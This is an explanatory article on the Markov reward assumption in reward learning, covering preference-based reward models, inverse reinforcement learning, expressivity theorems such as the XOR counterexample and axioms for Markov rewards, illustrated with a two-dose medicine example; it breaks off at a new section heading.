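# The Markov reward assumption in reward learning, and what goes wrong when it fails

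## How rewards are learned, and what "Markov" assumes about the goal

Reward learning is a part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices, demonstrations or ratings, and expresses it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing an agent might do. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to collect as much reward as it can. Sometimes an engineer can write the reward function by hand. For chess, the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) assign 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write a reward function for these tasks in terms of a robot's sensors, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one, and reward learning uses those judgments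 to infer the reward function.

The whole approach rests on Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the claim that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out what a goal must be like for the claim to hold, without affirming or refuting it. The same question arises for any method that learns a reward, because each method can represent only some family of goals, called its goal model, and returns a member of that family whatever the person wants. The usual family is Markov rewards. Few papers on reward learning argue for this choice. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out that it follows implicitly from using a model that takes one step as input and outputs one number.

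### Decision processes, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. "Markov" refers to the transitions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption is about the environment, so it can hold even when the goal, and therefore the reward, depends on earlier events.

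The example used throughout is a patient who can take a dose of a medicine in the morning, in the evening, at both times or never. The patient has a choice in two states, morning and evening, and the two actions are to take the dose or skip it. Evening follows morning whatever the patient does, and the day ends after the evening. The state records only the time of day, so the evening state doesn't show whether the patient took the morning dose.

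A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A policy is stationary if it depends on the current state alone; for the patient, a stationary policy is a pair of probabilities, p for a morning dose and q for an evening one. A trajectory is one run of states and actions from the start to the end, or without end, and the patient's day has four possible ones. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

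G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Each term concerns one step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. The discount factor is usually below 1, which keeps the sum finite on endless trajectories, but for a day with two decisions it can be 1. The expected return J(π) of a policy π is the probability-weighted average of G over the trajectories that the policy produces. In an example from Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a robot on a grid receives −1 for every move until it reaches a target. Its return is minus the number of moves, so maximising expected return means minimising the mean time to the target.

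Expected return ranks all policies from worse to better. Here, "goal" strictly means such a ranking, and a reward expresses a goal in an environment if expected return ranks the policies exactly as the goal does. A weaker definition could require, for instance, only that the right policy rank first. Subramani and colleagues prefer the full ranking because training often fails to find the best policy, and the ranking of the imperfect policies then determines what the agent ends up doing.

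### Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure

An average over trajectories is awkward to handle, since there may be infinitely many of them, but the terms can be regrouped. At time t the policy makes the step (s, a, s′) with some probability, and each time it does so it earns γᵗR(s, a, s′). Adding up over time first, and over the different steps afterwards, gives

J(π) = Σ₍s,a,s′₎ R(s, a, s′) × [ Σₜ γᵗ · P(the step at time t is (s, a, s′)) ].

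The expression in square brackets does not involve the reward. It is the discounted expected number of times that the policy makes the step, and the list of these numbers for all steps is the policy's occupancy measure, η. With the rewards written as a list in the same order, the formula becomes a product of two vectors:

J(π) = η · R.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe policy evaluation as having two stages. The first turns a policy into an occupancy measure and does not depend on the reward. The second is a linear map from the occupancy measure to a number. The first stage handles the complications of the environment. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that expected payoff is a non-linear function of the policy and becomes linear only when written in terms of the occupancy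 measure.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the state-action occupancy measures achievable by stationary policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies. Because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, a reward defines a direction in this space, and the best policy is the one that lies farthest in that direction. For the patient, the solid is a square. The occupancy measure has four entries (dose and no dose, morning and evening), but p and q determine all four, and the corners of the square are the four possible days. Under any Markov reward, expected return plotted as height above the square forms a flat, possibly tilted, surface.

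*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) uses a linear program to test whether some reward produces a desired ordering of a given list of policies. Each desired comparison becomes a linear condition on the reward R, and the solver either finds a reward that meets all the conditions or reports that none exists.

However, the regrouping loses information about how actions at different times are related. Suppose one patient tosses a coin each morning and takes the morning dose on heads or the evening dose on tails, and so takes exactly one dose every day. Another patient tosses a fresh coin each morning and evening to decide whether to take that dose, and sometimes takes two doses or none. Each takes the morning dose on half of all days and the evening dose on half of all days. Their occupancy measures are identical, so every Markov reward gives them the same expected return. The first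 patient's rule is not stationary, because the evening choice requires remembering the morning toss, but the formula for η still applies.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In the most common form of reward learning, people compare pairs of trajectories or parts of trajectories. Christiano and colleagues showed raters two video clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which was better. They used the answers to fit a neural network r that takes an observation and an action and outputs a number. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the network's current output while the raters kept answering. Raters saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. It took about an hour of their time to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task for which nobody had a hand-written reward.

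To get from answers to a reward one needs an assumption about how the answers come about. Christiano and colleagues took the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons, and applied it to summed rewards. Write r(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps of clip A. The probability that the rater prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

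Only the difference between the two sums matters. Equal sums give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Chess ratings work in the same way, with the gap between two players' points predicting how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

loss(r) = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A) ],

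where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the rater chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; if the rater called the clips equally good, both are one half. Pairs that the rater could not compare stay out of the data.

This formula contains two assumptions that are easy to run together. One concerns the link from goal to feedback: a rater chooses the clip with the higher score, with errors that become rarer as the gap widens. The other concerns the goal itself, and it enters at r(A), where the score of a clip is a sum of numbers that the network assigns to the steps one at a time. Either can change without the other. Christiano and colleagues did alter the link, by supposing that raters answer at random 10% of the time, and left the sum alone. One could do the reverse and let r(A) be any function of the entire clip, and the exponentials and the loss would stay as they are. (Other accounts of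 the link come up in "When feedback does not report summed reward".)

Reward learning still commonly scores a trajectory by summing rewards over its steps. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the same model and loss as the standard starting point, with discounted rewards inside the exponentials. The paper's own method encodes each state and action separately, then aggregates the codes over time into a learned summary of the trajectory, a design the paper calls additive. The score is linear in that summary, so it is again a sum over steps, and no step's contribution depends on what came before.

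### Learning a reward from demonstrations

The other main approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. It is called "inverse" because reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour.

Here too the method needs a link, usually called a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate count three standard ones. The simplest takes the demonstrator to be optimal. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes and gives the probability of action a in state s as

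P(a | s) = exp βQ(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp βQ(s, a′).

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. In the remaining model, maximal causal entropy, the demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping its choice of actions random.

A common way to infer the reward is to match features. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). The learner looks for weights w whose optimal policy has the same expected discounted feature totals as the expert. Many weights may meet this condition, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous even when the goal is Markov. Maximum-entropy methods resolve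 part of this ambiguity by choosing the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's features. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(w · f(τ)), and the learner picks the w that makes the demonstrations most likely.

The Boltzmann model represents the goal through Q(s, a), which has one value per state and action however the agent got there. The maximum-entropy formula represents it through f(τ), which need not be a sum over steps; one of the features could be "took two doses today". The goal model becomes Markov once the features are counts that accumulate step by step, as in the matching condition above. Adding up the features then discards the same information from the data that the reward leaves out. If φ records only the time of day and whether the patient took a dose, the two coin-tossing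 patients produce identical feature totals, and no choice of weights can distinguish them.

### What "Markov reward" bundles together

Writers often use "Markov reward" for the whole standard set-up, which combines five assumptions. Only one of them is Markov in the strict sense, the assumption that the reward for a step depends on that step (state, action and next state) and not on what came before. Bowling and colleagues use the term this way, for a reward that the agent can compute from its most immediate experience. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) calls this the key assumption of reinforcement learning, but notes that in many practical tasks the reward depends on history when the states are described in the most natural way. The other assumptions can hold without it. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each reward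 depend on all observations and actions so far, but still adds the rewards up and averages over chance.

How much this assumption excludes depends on what the state contains. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward network the last four observations rather than one, and they remark that in general a network could take the whole sequence as input. Van Roy raises the harder problem that a person judging an agent's behaviour may use a different notion of state from the one the engineers built. A goal that is Markov in the person's state may not be Markov in the engineers' state, so the learner would have to discover the person's state along with the reward.

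The next assumption is that the rewards from each step are added up, with a fixed discount. This fails for someone who judges a day of illness by its worst hour, because the day's score is then the maximum of the hourly scores and not their sum, even though each hour's score depends only on the pain in that hour. Even where adding is right, the discount is a choice. Christiano and colleagues use none within a clip, which they say amounts to modelling the human as indifferent to when things happen. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary between transitions, so that one formula covers discounted, episodic and long-run average rewards, though every reward in it is still Markov.

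When outcomes are uncertain, policies are compared by their average return, so the size of the returns matters as well as their order. Knox gives a successful drive a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is the order everybody wants. With these numbers, a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4. That ranks it above staying parked, and a human stakeholder may well disagree. A larger penalty for the crash would fix this case, but some attitudes to risk can't be captured by any per-step rewards, as a later section discusses. Bowling and colleagues also separate averaging from adding in their axioms. The four classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern yield a utility that can be averaged, and a fifth axiom is needed to break that utility into discounted Markov rewards.

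A further assumption is that one scalar reward is enough to express the goal. A patient may care about pain and about staying alert, and may refuse to trade any alertness for relief until the pain falls below some level. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, model such problems as several reward functions and a rule for ranking policies by all of them. Each reward function can be Markov by itself.

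The last assumption is that the reward does not depend on what the environment makes possible. The instruction "never be out of reach of a hospital" is about what the patient could do, and a patient who obeys it may never visit a hospital. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. They write the reward as a function of the state, the action and the transition function, so the same step can earn different rewards in different environments. Computing this reward requires knowing the transition function but not the past.

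These distinctions matter for diagnosis because a remedy for one failure may not help with another. For example, adding memory to the state will not tell an agent which exits would be open in a new building. Skalse and Abate note that most reward-learning algorithms fit a scalar Markov reward to their data, and therefore implicitly make all of these assumptions.

### Two doses that do not add up

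The patient's medicine can now be given its true values. One dose a day helps, at whichever time, and two are harmful.

| Doses taken | True value | Total under per-dose rewards m and e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Morning only | 1 | m |
| Evening only | 1 | e |
| Both | −10 | m + e |

The second row requires m = 1, and the third requires e = 1. No other values get the single doses right, but these give a total of 2 for two doses, when the true value is −10.

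Adding rewards for skipping a dose does not help, and neither does a discount. Suppose the morning step earns x₁ with a dose and x₀ without, and the evening step earns y₁ with a dose and y₀ without. The four returns are x₀ + γy₀, x₁ + γy₀, x₀ + γy₁ and x₁ + γy₁. Whatever the numbers, the first and last add up to the same total as the middle two, but the true values add up to −10 for the first and last and 2 for the middle two. Letting the discount depend on the morning's action, as Bowling and colleagues would allow, does not help either. The evening dose would have to change the total by −11 after a morning dose and by +1 otherwise, but a discount is never negative, so it can shrink the effect of the evening dose but cannot reverse its sign.

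The sum gets the order of the outcomes wrong as well as their values, because if it ranks each single dose above none, it must rank two doses above one. Every Markov reward also gives the two coin-tossing patients the same score, although their true expected values differ. The patient who always takes exactly one dose has a true expected value of 1. The patient who tosses again each time takes no doses on a quarter of days, one on half and two on a quarter, which averages ½ − 2½ = −2.

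Of the five assumptions, this goal breaks only the strictly Markov one. A single number scores each day, averaging over days causes no problem, and what else the patient could have done doesn't matter. The step rewards also add up to the day's score if they can depend on earlier steps. Bowling and colleagues give a general way to construct such rewards, which is to reward each step by the change it makes in the value of the history so far. A first dose then earns 1 at either time, a skipped dose earns 0, and an evening dose after a morning dose earns −11, so that two doses total −10. In general such a reward needs the full history, but here it needs only whether the patient took a morning dose, which the evening state does not record.

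## Which goals a Markov reward can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" but doesn't define a goal. Whether it holds for Markov rewards depends on the definition. If a goal is one particular way of behaving, some Markov reward always makes that behaviour optimal. If a goal is a set of acceptable behaviours, or a ranking of behaviours or outcomes, no Markov reward can express some goals, including the two-dose patient's.

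### A single policy

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to construct a Markov reward that makes any given stationary deterministic policy optimal. The reward is +1 when the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes in the current state, and −1 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy collects +1 at every step, which is the most that any behaviour can collect.

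Suppose the chosen policy for the patient is to take the morning dose and skip the evening one. A day with only the morning dose then returns 2. A day with no dose and a day with both doses each return 0, although their true values are 0 and −10. A day with only the evening dose returns −2, the lowest of the four, although it is just as good as the chosen policy. The recipe ranks the right policy first, but it scores the others only by how many of their actions differ from it, regardless of how those differences affect the patient.

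This is enough if only the optimal policy matters. But training often stops short of the optimum, which is why Subramani and colleagues wanted the whole ranking. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a related point from Sutton and Barto's textbook, that an agent can try to maximise a quantity without ever reaching the maximum. Under the patient's +1/−1 reward, an imperfectly trained agent gets the same return for two doses as for none, so the reward does not steer it away from the harmful option.

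*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* illustrates the same gap with a small grid that contains a goal cell and a fire. If the task is just "reach the goal as quickly as possible", then walking into the fire and standing still forever count equally as failures, although most people would distinguish between them.

### Sets and rankings of policies

The same paper imagines a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task can take three forms:

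- a set of acceptable policies;
- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.

The setting is a finite environment with stationary, deterministic policies and a discount factor that is part of the environment. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest expected return from the start state. It expresses an ordering if returns agree with every comparison in the ordering. The main negative theorem is that, for each kind of task, some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

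The proof needs only one example, named XOR after the logical operation "one or the other, but not both". It has two states, s₀ (the start) and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The policy π₁₂ takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the other three policies are named the same way. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, which use each action in exactly one state. "Take exactly one dose a day" is a task of this kind. Suppose some Markov reward makes π₁₂ and π₂₁ tie for best.

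1. A policy that is best from the start must take a best action in every state it reaches, because otherwise a switch to a better action there would raise its return.
2. Since π₁₂ is best, a₁ is a best action in s₀ and a₂ is a best action in s₁.
3. Since π₂₁ is also best, a₂ is a best action in s₀ and a₁ is a best action in s₁.
4. Both actions therefore tie in both states. Any policy that takes a best action everywhere is itself best, so π₁₁ and π₂₂ tie with the other two, and these are the policies that the task forbids.

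Steps 2 and 3 assume that both acceptable policies reach s₁. If one of them does not, it behaves exactly like a forbidden policy that differs from it only in s₁, and no reward can separate the two. The task therefore has no Markov reward for any transitions or discount, so letting Alice choose them does not help. For orderings of trajectories, the sums in "Two doses that do not add up" already give the result. The returns of the two good trajectories add up to the same total as those of the two bad ones, so no Markov reward can rank both good trajectories above both bad ones.

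The argument extends to larger environments. No Markov reward can make two policies that differ in two or more states the only acceptable ones, because a policy that copies one of them in some states and the other elsewhere will tie with them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the 2021 theorem as the stronger claim that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. The argument supports this claim for any environment with at least two states and a choice of actions in each. The claim fails for an environment with a single state, where each policy is one action and Alice can reward the acceptable actions with 1 and the others with 0.

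A less artificial example is an agent on a grid with the task "always move in the same direction". The state is the agent's coordinates, and the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose the agent may start in any cell. If a Markov reward makes all four policies optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell, and an agent that moves at random does just as well. The state doesn't include the direction the agent was last moving. Adding it would help, as the next section discusses.

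The paper also gives another type of counterexample, in which the task requires a particular action in a state that the agent never visits. No reward can express this requirement, but it has no effect on what happens. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that policies that produce the same histories are equally good. It seems right not to count these tasks against Markov rewards. XOR is different, because one dose and two doses produce different histories.

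Some failures disappear under a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. For example, the task "never take two doses" accepts three of the patient's four policies. If those three must tie, the double dose ties with them. Under the looser standard, a reward of −1 per dose works, with returns of 0 for no dose, −1 for a single dose at either time and −2 for both. However, this reward also ranks taking no medicine above taking one dose, a preference that was not part of the task. No Markov reward can express XOR even under the looser standard.

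### Finding the reward, or showing that there is none

The linear program from the previous section turns each comparison between two listed policies into a condition on the reward. With a set of acceptable policies, the number of comparisons could be enormous, since every acceptable policy must beat every unacceptable one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* shows that it is enough to compare the acceptable policies with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in a single state. Any policy that is not optimal can be made optimal by improving the action in one state at a time. A series of improvements that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through the fringe to enter it. Each unacceptable policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, so if the acceptable policies beat the fringe, they beat every other unacceptable policy too.

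The program first computes the occupancy measure η of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy. It then finds the rewards R that give the largest margin ε. η · R must be the same for all acceptable policies and at least ε lower for every fringe policy. Without the margin, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy all the conditions, because every policy would tie. If the largest ε is positive, the program returns R. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses the task.

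One can do this by hand for "exactly one dose a day". The step rewards are again x₁ and x₀ for the morning and y₁ and y₀ for the evening, with no discount. The fringe consists of no dose and both doses. The program needs

x₁ + y₀ = x₀ + y₁ (the two single doses tie),

x₁ + y₀ ≥ x₀ + y₀ + ε (a morning dose beats none),

x₁ + y₀ ≥ x₁ + y₁ + ε (a morning dose beats both).

The second line requires x₁ to be at least ε larger than x₀, and the third requires y₀ to be at least ε larger than y₁. The left side of the first line is therefore at least 2ε larger than the right side. But the two sides are equal, so ε cannot be positive.

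The method runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some power of the input size. It can still be slow when the task is a complete ranking, because the input has to list every deterministic policy, and 20 states with two actions give more than a million. The program also needs the transition function, to compute the occupancy measures, and rewards that can take any numerical value. The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard if Alice may use only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, so an efficient general method for that case probably does not exist.

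When a suitable reward exists, an agent can learn the task well from it. In one experiment, Alice's task was a set of two very cautious policies for the grid with the fire, where each move had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, soon learned one of these policies from the reward that the program had built. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learned behaviour fell slightly short of matching either policy, because that reward leads to somewhat different behaviour. The fast learning is unsurprising, since the program built its reward from the acceptable policies it was given.

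### One task in several environments

Alice may not know which environment Bob will act in. If she has a finite list of possible environments, she can put the conditions from all of them into one linear program, which finds a common reward if there is one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that there may be none, even when each environment has a reward that expresses the task.

In the paper's example, the start state leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and the task is to take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In the first environment, a₁ keeps the agent where it is and a₂ moves it to the other state. An agent that does the task ends up in s₁ permanently, so a reward of 1 in s₁ and −1 in s₂ expresses the task. In the second environment, the actions have the opposite effects and the agent ends up in s₂ permanently. The rewards would have to be reversed, so no reward that depends on the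 state alone works in both environments.

This example depends on the restriction to state-only rewards, since a reward that also depends on the action can solve it by favoring a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that similar cases exist for richer Markov rewards. Such a case is easy to construct for orderings of policies. Suppose an agent faces one of two situations, each with a right action and a wrong one. The task ranks "always right" first, "always wrong" last, and "right only in the first situation" level with "right only in the second". If the situations are equally likely, the two mistakes must reduce the reward by the same amount. If the first situation is twice as likely, a mistake in it must reduce the reward by half as much as a mistake in the second. Each of these environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward suits both, even if it depends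 on the state, the action and the next state.

A learned reward that expresses a policy ordering in the environment the data came from may therefore not express the same ordering after deployment. However, there is little reason to want a fixed ordering here. Someone who cares about the consequences of mistakes would change the ranking of the two middle policies once one situation became more common. A reward that represents those consequences correctly gives the new ranking without adjustment.

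### How common the failures are

The same paper tested how common inexpressible tasks are by running the linear program on randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies, with 200 sets for each data point. By default, the environments had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and a randomly chosen transition function. The experiment varied, one at a time, the number of actions, states and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

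In nearly all settings, some of the random tasks had no Markov reward. More tasks had one under the looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew and as the policies in them became less alike. The XOR argument explains the second effect, because policies that differ in many states have many mixtures, which must all have the same value as the original policies.

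These results show that inexpressible tasks are common among random sets of policies in tiny environments. They don't measure what share of human goals is inexpressible, because people don't pick acceptable policies at random. Someone who accepts two routes to the station will usually accept a mixture of the two. The paper also warns that the trends probably depend on the environments used.

### Five conditions on preferences

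To find what all expressible goals have in common, Bowling and colleagues define a goal without reference to any environment, as a preference relation over histories and gambles between them. A history is a finite sequence of observation-action pairs. One policy is then at least as good as another if the distribution of histories it produces is at least as good at every length from some point on.

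In the table, A, B and C are probability distributions over histories. A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good. The mixture pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise, and t·A is A with the step t added to the front of each history.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
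| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one does not change their order | For 0 < p < 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C |
| Continuity | A middling prospect is as good as some gamble between a better and a worse one | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A step at the front scales every difference between continuations by one factor, γ(t) | [1/(1+γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1+γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A |

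The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Preferences satisfy them exactly when there is a utility u, one number per history, whose expected value ranks all gambles as the preferences do. Independence is the most disputed. For instance, it requires a patient who prefers a day with one dose to a day with none to keep that preference when a coin toss may replace either day with a day in hospital. The section on risk and several objectives covers goals that break independence or continuity.

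The four axioms guarantee a reward that may depend on the whole history, by the construction applied to the patient in the previous section. The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov. In the simplest case, where γ(t) is 1, it requires indifference between two fair coin tosses. One gives either "A after the step t" or "B on its own", and the other gives either "B after the step t" or "A on its own". The tosses differ only in which continuation follows t. For other values of γ(t), the odds change to allow for discounting.

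In terms of utility, the condition becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

The reward now follows in one step. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the single step t. This gives

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

and applying it repeatedly to the rest of the history turns u into a discounted sum of per-step rewards. The converse also holds, since any utility of this form satisfies the axiom. Bowling and colleagues call the result the Markov Reward Theorem: preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step, reproduces them.

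The two-dose patient's preferences violate the fifth axiom. Let t be a morning dose, A an evening dose and B a skipped evening dose. As the previous section showed, A is worth 1 more than B on its own but 11 less after t. The axiom would require −11 = γ(t) × 1, which no discount between 0 and 1 satisfies. In the coin-toss version, the patient would have to be indifferent between a fair gamble on two doses or none, worth −5 on average, and a guaranteed single dose, worth 1.

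The theorem covers all conceivable histories, so it does not settle whether a Markov reward can express a goal in a particular environment. If a patient can get the medicine only in the evening, she can never take two doses, and a reward of 1 for the evening dose expresses the goal. The failure appears only where she can take both doses. The linear program complements the theorem by testing a task in a given environment.

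Psychologists, above all Kahneman and Tversky, have shown that people's choices often violate the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone who pursues it, so irrational behaviour does not prove that the goal is irrational. This defends the theorem but does little to help reward learning, which must infer goals from people's behaviour and answers. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs r and γ from preferences that are assumed to satisfy the axioms. It sorts short histories and, for each one, searches for the odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst history is equally preferred.

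When a designer sets the goal for a separate agent, Bowling and colleagues apply the axioms to what the designer observes. The mismatch Van Roy describes between two notions of state can therefore arise in this case too.

### Weaker and stronger conditions

Before the fifth axiom was proposed, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also started from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and added one of three progressively stronger conditions.

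The weakest, memorylessness, requires that the past never change the order of possible futures. If L and M are gambles over what happens from a given state onwards, and τ is a trajectory that ends in that state, then

τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M.

Preferences with this property have a utility of the form u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where m(t) is a positive multiplier that may exceed 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom when the discount is also allowed to exceed 1. The patient example violates memorylessness because an evening dose is better than none on its own but worse than none after a morning dose.

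The next condition, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1, which leaves a plain sum of rewards. An agent can then optimise each part of a trajectory separately, but additivity rules out some preferences, even memoryless ones. Suppose a strong sedative gives a patient 1 unit of relief in the morning but leaves her so drowsy that the evening counts for only a tenth of its value. Without the sedative, the morning is worth 0 and the evening counts in full. An evening with friends is worth 10 and an evening alone is worth 9. Taken separately, the sedative gives the better morning and the friends give the better evening, but together they come to 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while no sedative and an evening alone come to 9. A reward with a variable discount can produce this ranking, but a plain sum of one fixed reward for the morning and one for the evening can't.

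Under the strongest condition, path-obliviousness, only the start and end of a trajectory matter. The utility is then φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention chess as a task of this kind and figure skating as one where the whole performance counts. They also warn that in inverse reinforcement learning, a plain reward function may represent an agent's preferences badly unless those preferences are known to be additive.

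Both teams build on Pitis's *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). According to Bowling and colleagues, Pitis argued that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference one might consider rational, and gave axioms under which the discount should depend on the state and action. The outcomes in his theory are state-policy pairs. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their own approach simpler because it uses finite trajectories as outcomes and adds one axiom where Pitis needed several.

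Even with a variable discount, a Markov reward cannot express some goals. Pitis's later *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives one such case in its title. For example, suppose a patient gives equal weight to comfort and health, but discounts comfort by half for each day of delay and health by only a tenth. Offered 3 units of comfort or 2 units of health today, she takes the comfort. If the same choice comes tomorrow, the comfort is worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to her today and the health is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so she plans to take the health. The day of delay reverses her preference between the two futures, whatever happens on that day, which violates memorylessness. To follow her plan, the agent needs a reward that depends on how much time has passed since she made it.

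### Whether a goal is a complete ranking

Every definition in the axiomatic results depends on the assumption that a person can rank all prospects. Abel and colleagues object that this assumption, called completeness, excludes goals with incomparable values. Their examples, which draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, include happiness versus justice and a walk on the beach versus breakfast. In each pair, it is hard to say which is better without first asking "better for what?"

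A patient who is exactly indifferent between two treatments should prefer one of them if it becomes slightly cheaper, but a patient who can't compare them may still have no preference. A scalar reward can represent indifference but not incomparability, because any two expected returns are either equal or one is higher.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* treats a partial ordering as expressible if some reward agrees with the comparisons a person makes. Unranked pairs put no condition on the reward, and many incomplete goals are expressible in this sense. But training still uses the complete ranking that the reward defines, so the agent will act on comparisons that nobody made. Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that their raters could not compare, but the fitted network still assigned a score to both clips in every such pair.

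Researchers also disagree about what should be ranked. Defining goals by policies makes expressibility easy to test, but Bowling and colleagues find the results unsatisfying because, if the goal already specifies how to behave, an intelligent agent can only carry out the policy or rewrite it in another form. That objection applies fully to the +1/−1 recipe, which requires specifying the right action in every state before training begins. It applies less to a ranking by outcomes, as in the two-dose example, where the agent still has to find out which behaviour leads to a good day.

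Abel and Ho give another reason to keep goals separate from behaviour. Goals can be combined, but combining the best policy for each goal generally doesn't give the best policy for the combined goal. In their example, a rat has two goals. One is to get a large piece of cheese and a small piece on the left, and the other is to get the same large piece and a small piece on the right. Averaging the best paths for the two goals gives a path straight up the middle, which misses both small pieces. To collect all three pieces, the rat has to combine the goals before planning its path.

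One proposal treats a reward function as the syntax of a goal and a preference over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they rank policies in the same way. Its example is a runner who trains for a marathon and rewards herself whenever she improves on the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for slower days, her best strategy is to repeatedly slow down and improve again. With the right penalty, the daily rewards change how her goal is expressed without changing which behaviour is best.

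On this account, expressivity concerns which meanings a given syntax can convey, and the theorems above establish which ones Markov rewards can convey. Whether preferences are the right kind of meaning remains open. Abel and Ho expect that any account of goals connected to experience can ultimately be expressed as some preference relation. Two years earlier, Abel and colleagues were less committed, calling preferences just another language for goals and saying that others likely exist. Abel and Ho also ask whether a theory should start from preferences or from rewards. Reinforcement learning has mostly started from rewards, and they suggest that researchers chose the rules for adding rewards up largely because those rules make values easy to compute.

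## Goals that depend on what happened earlier

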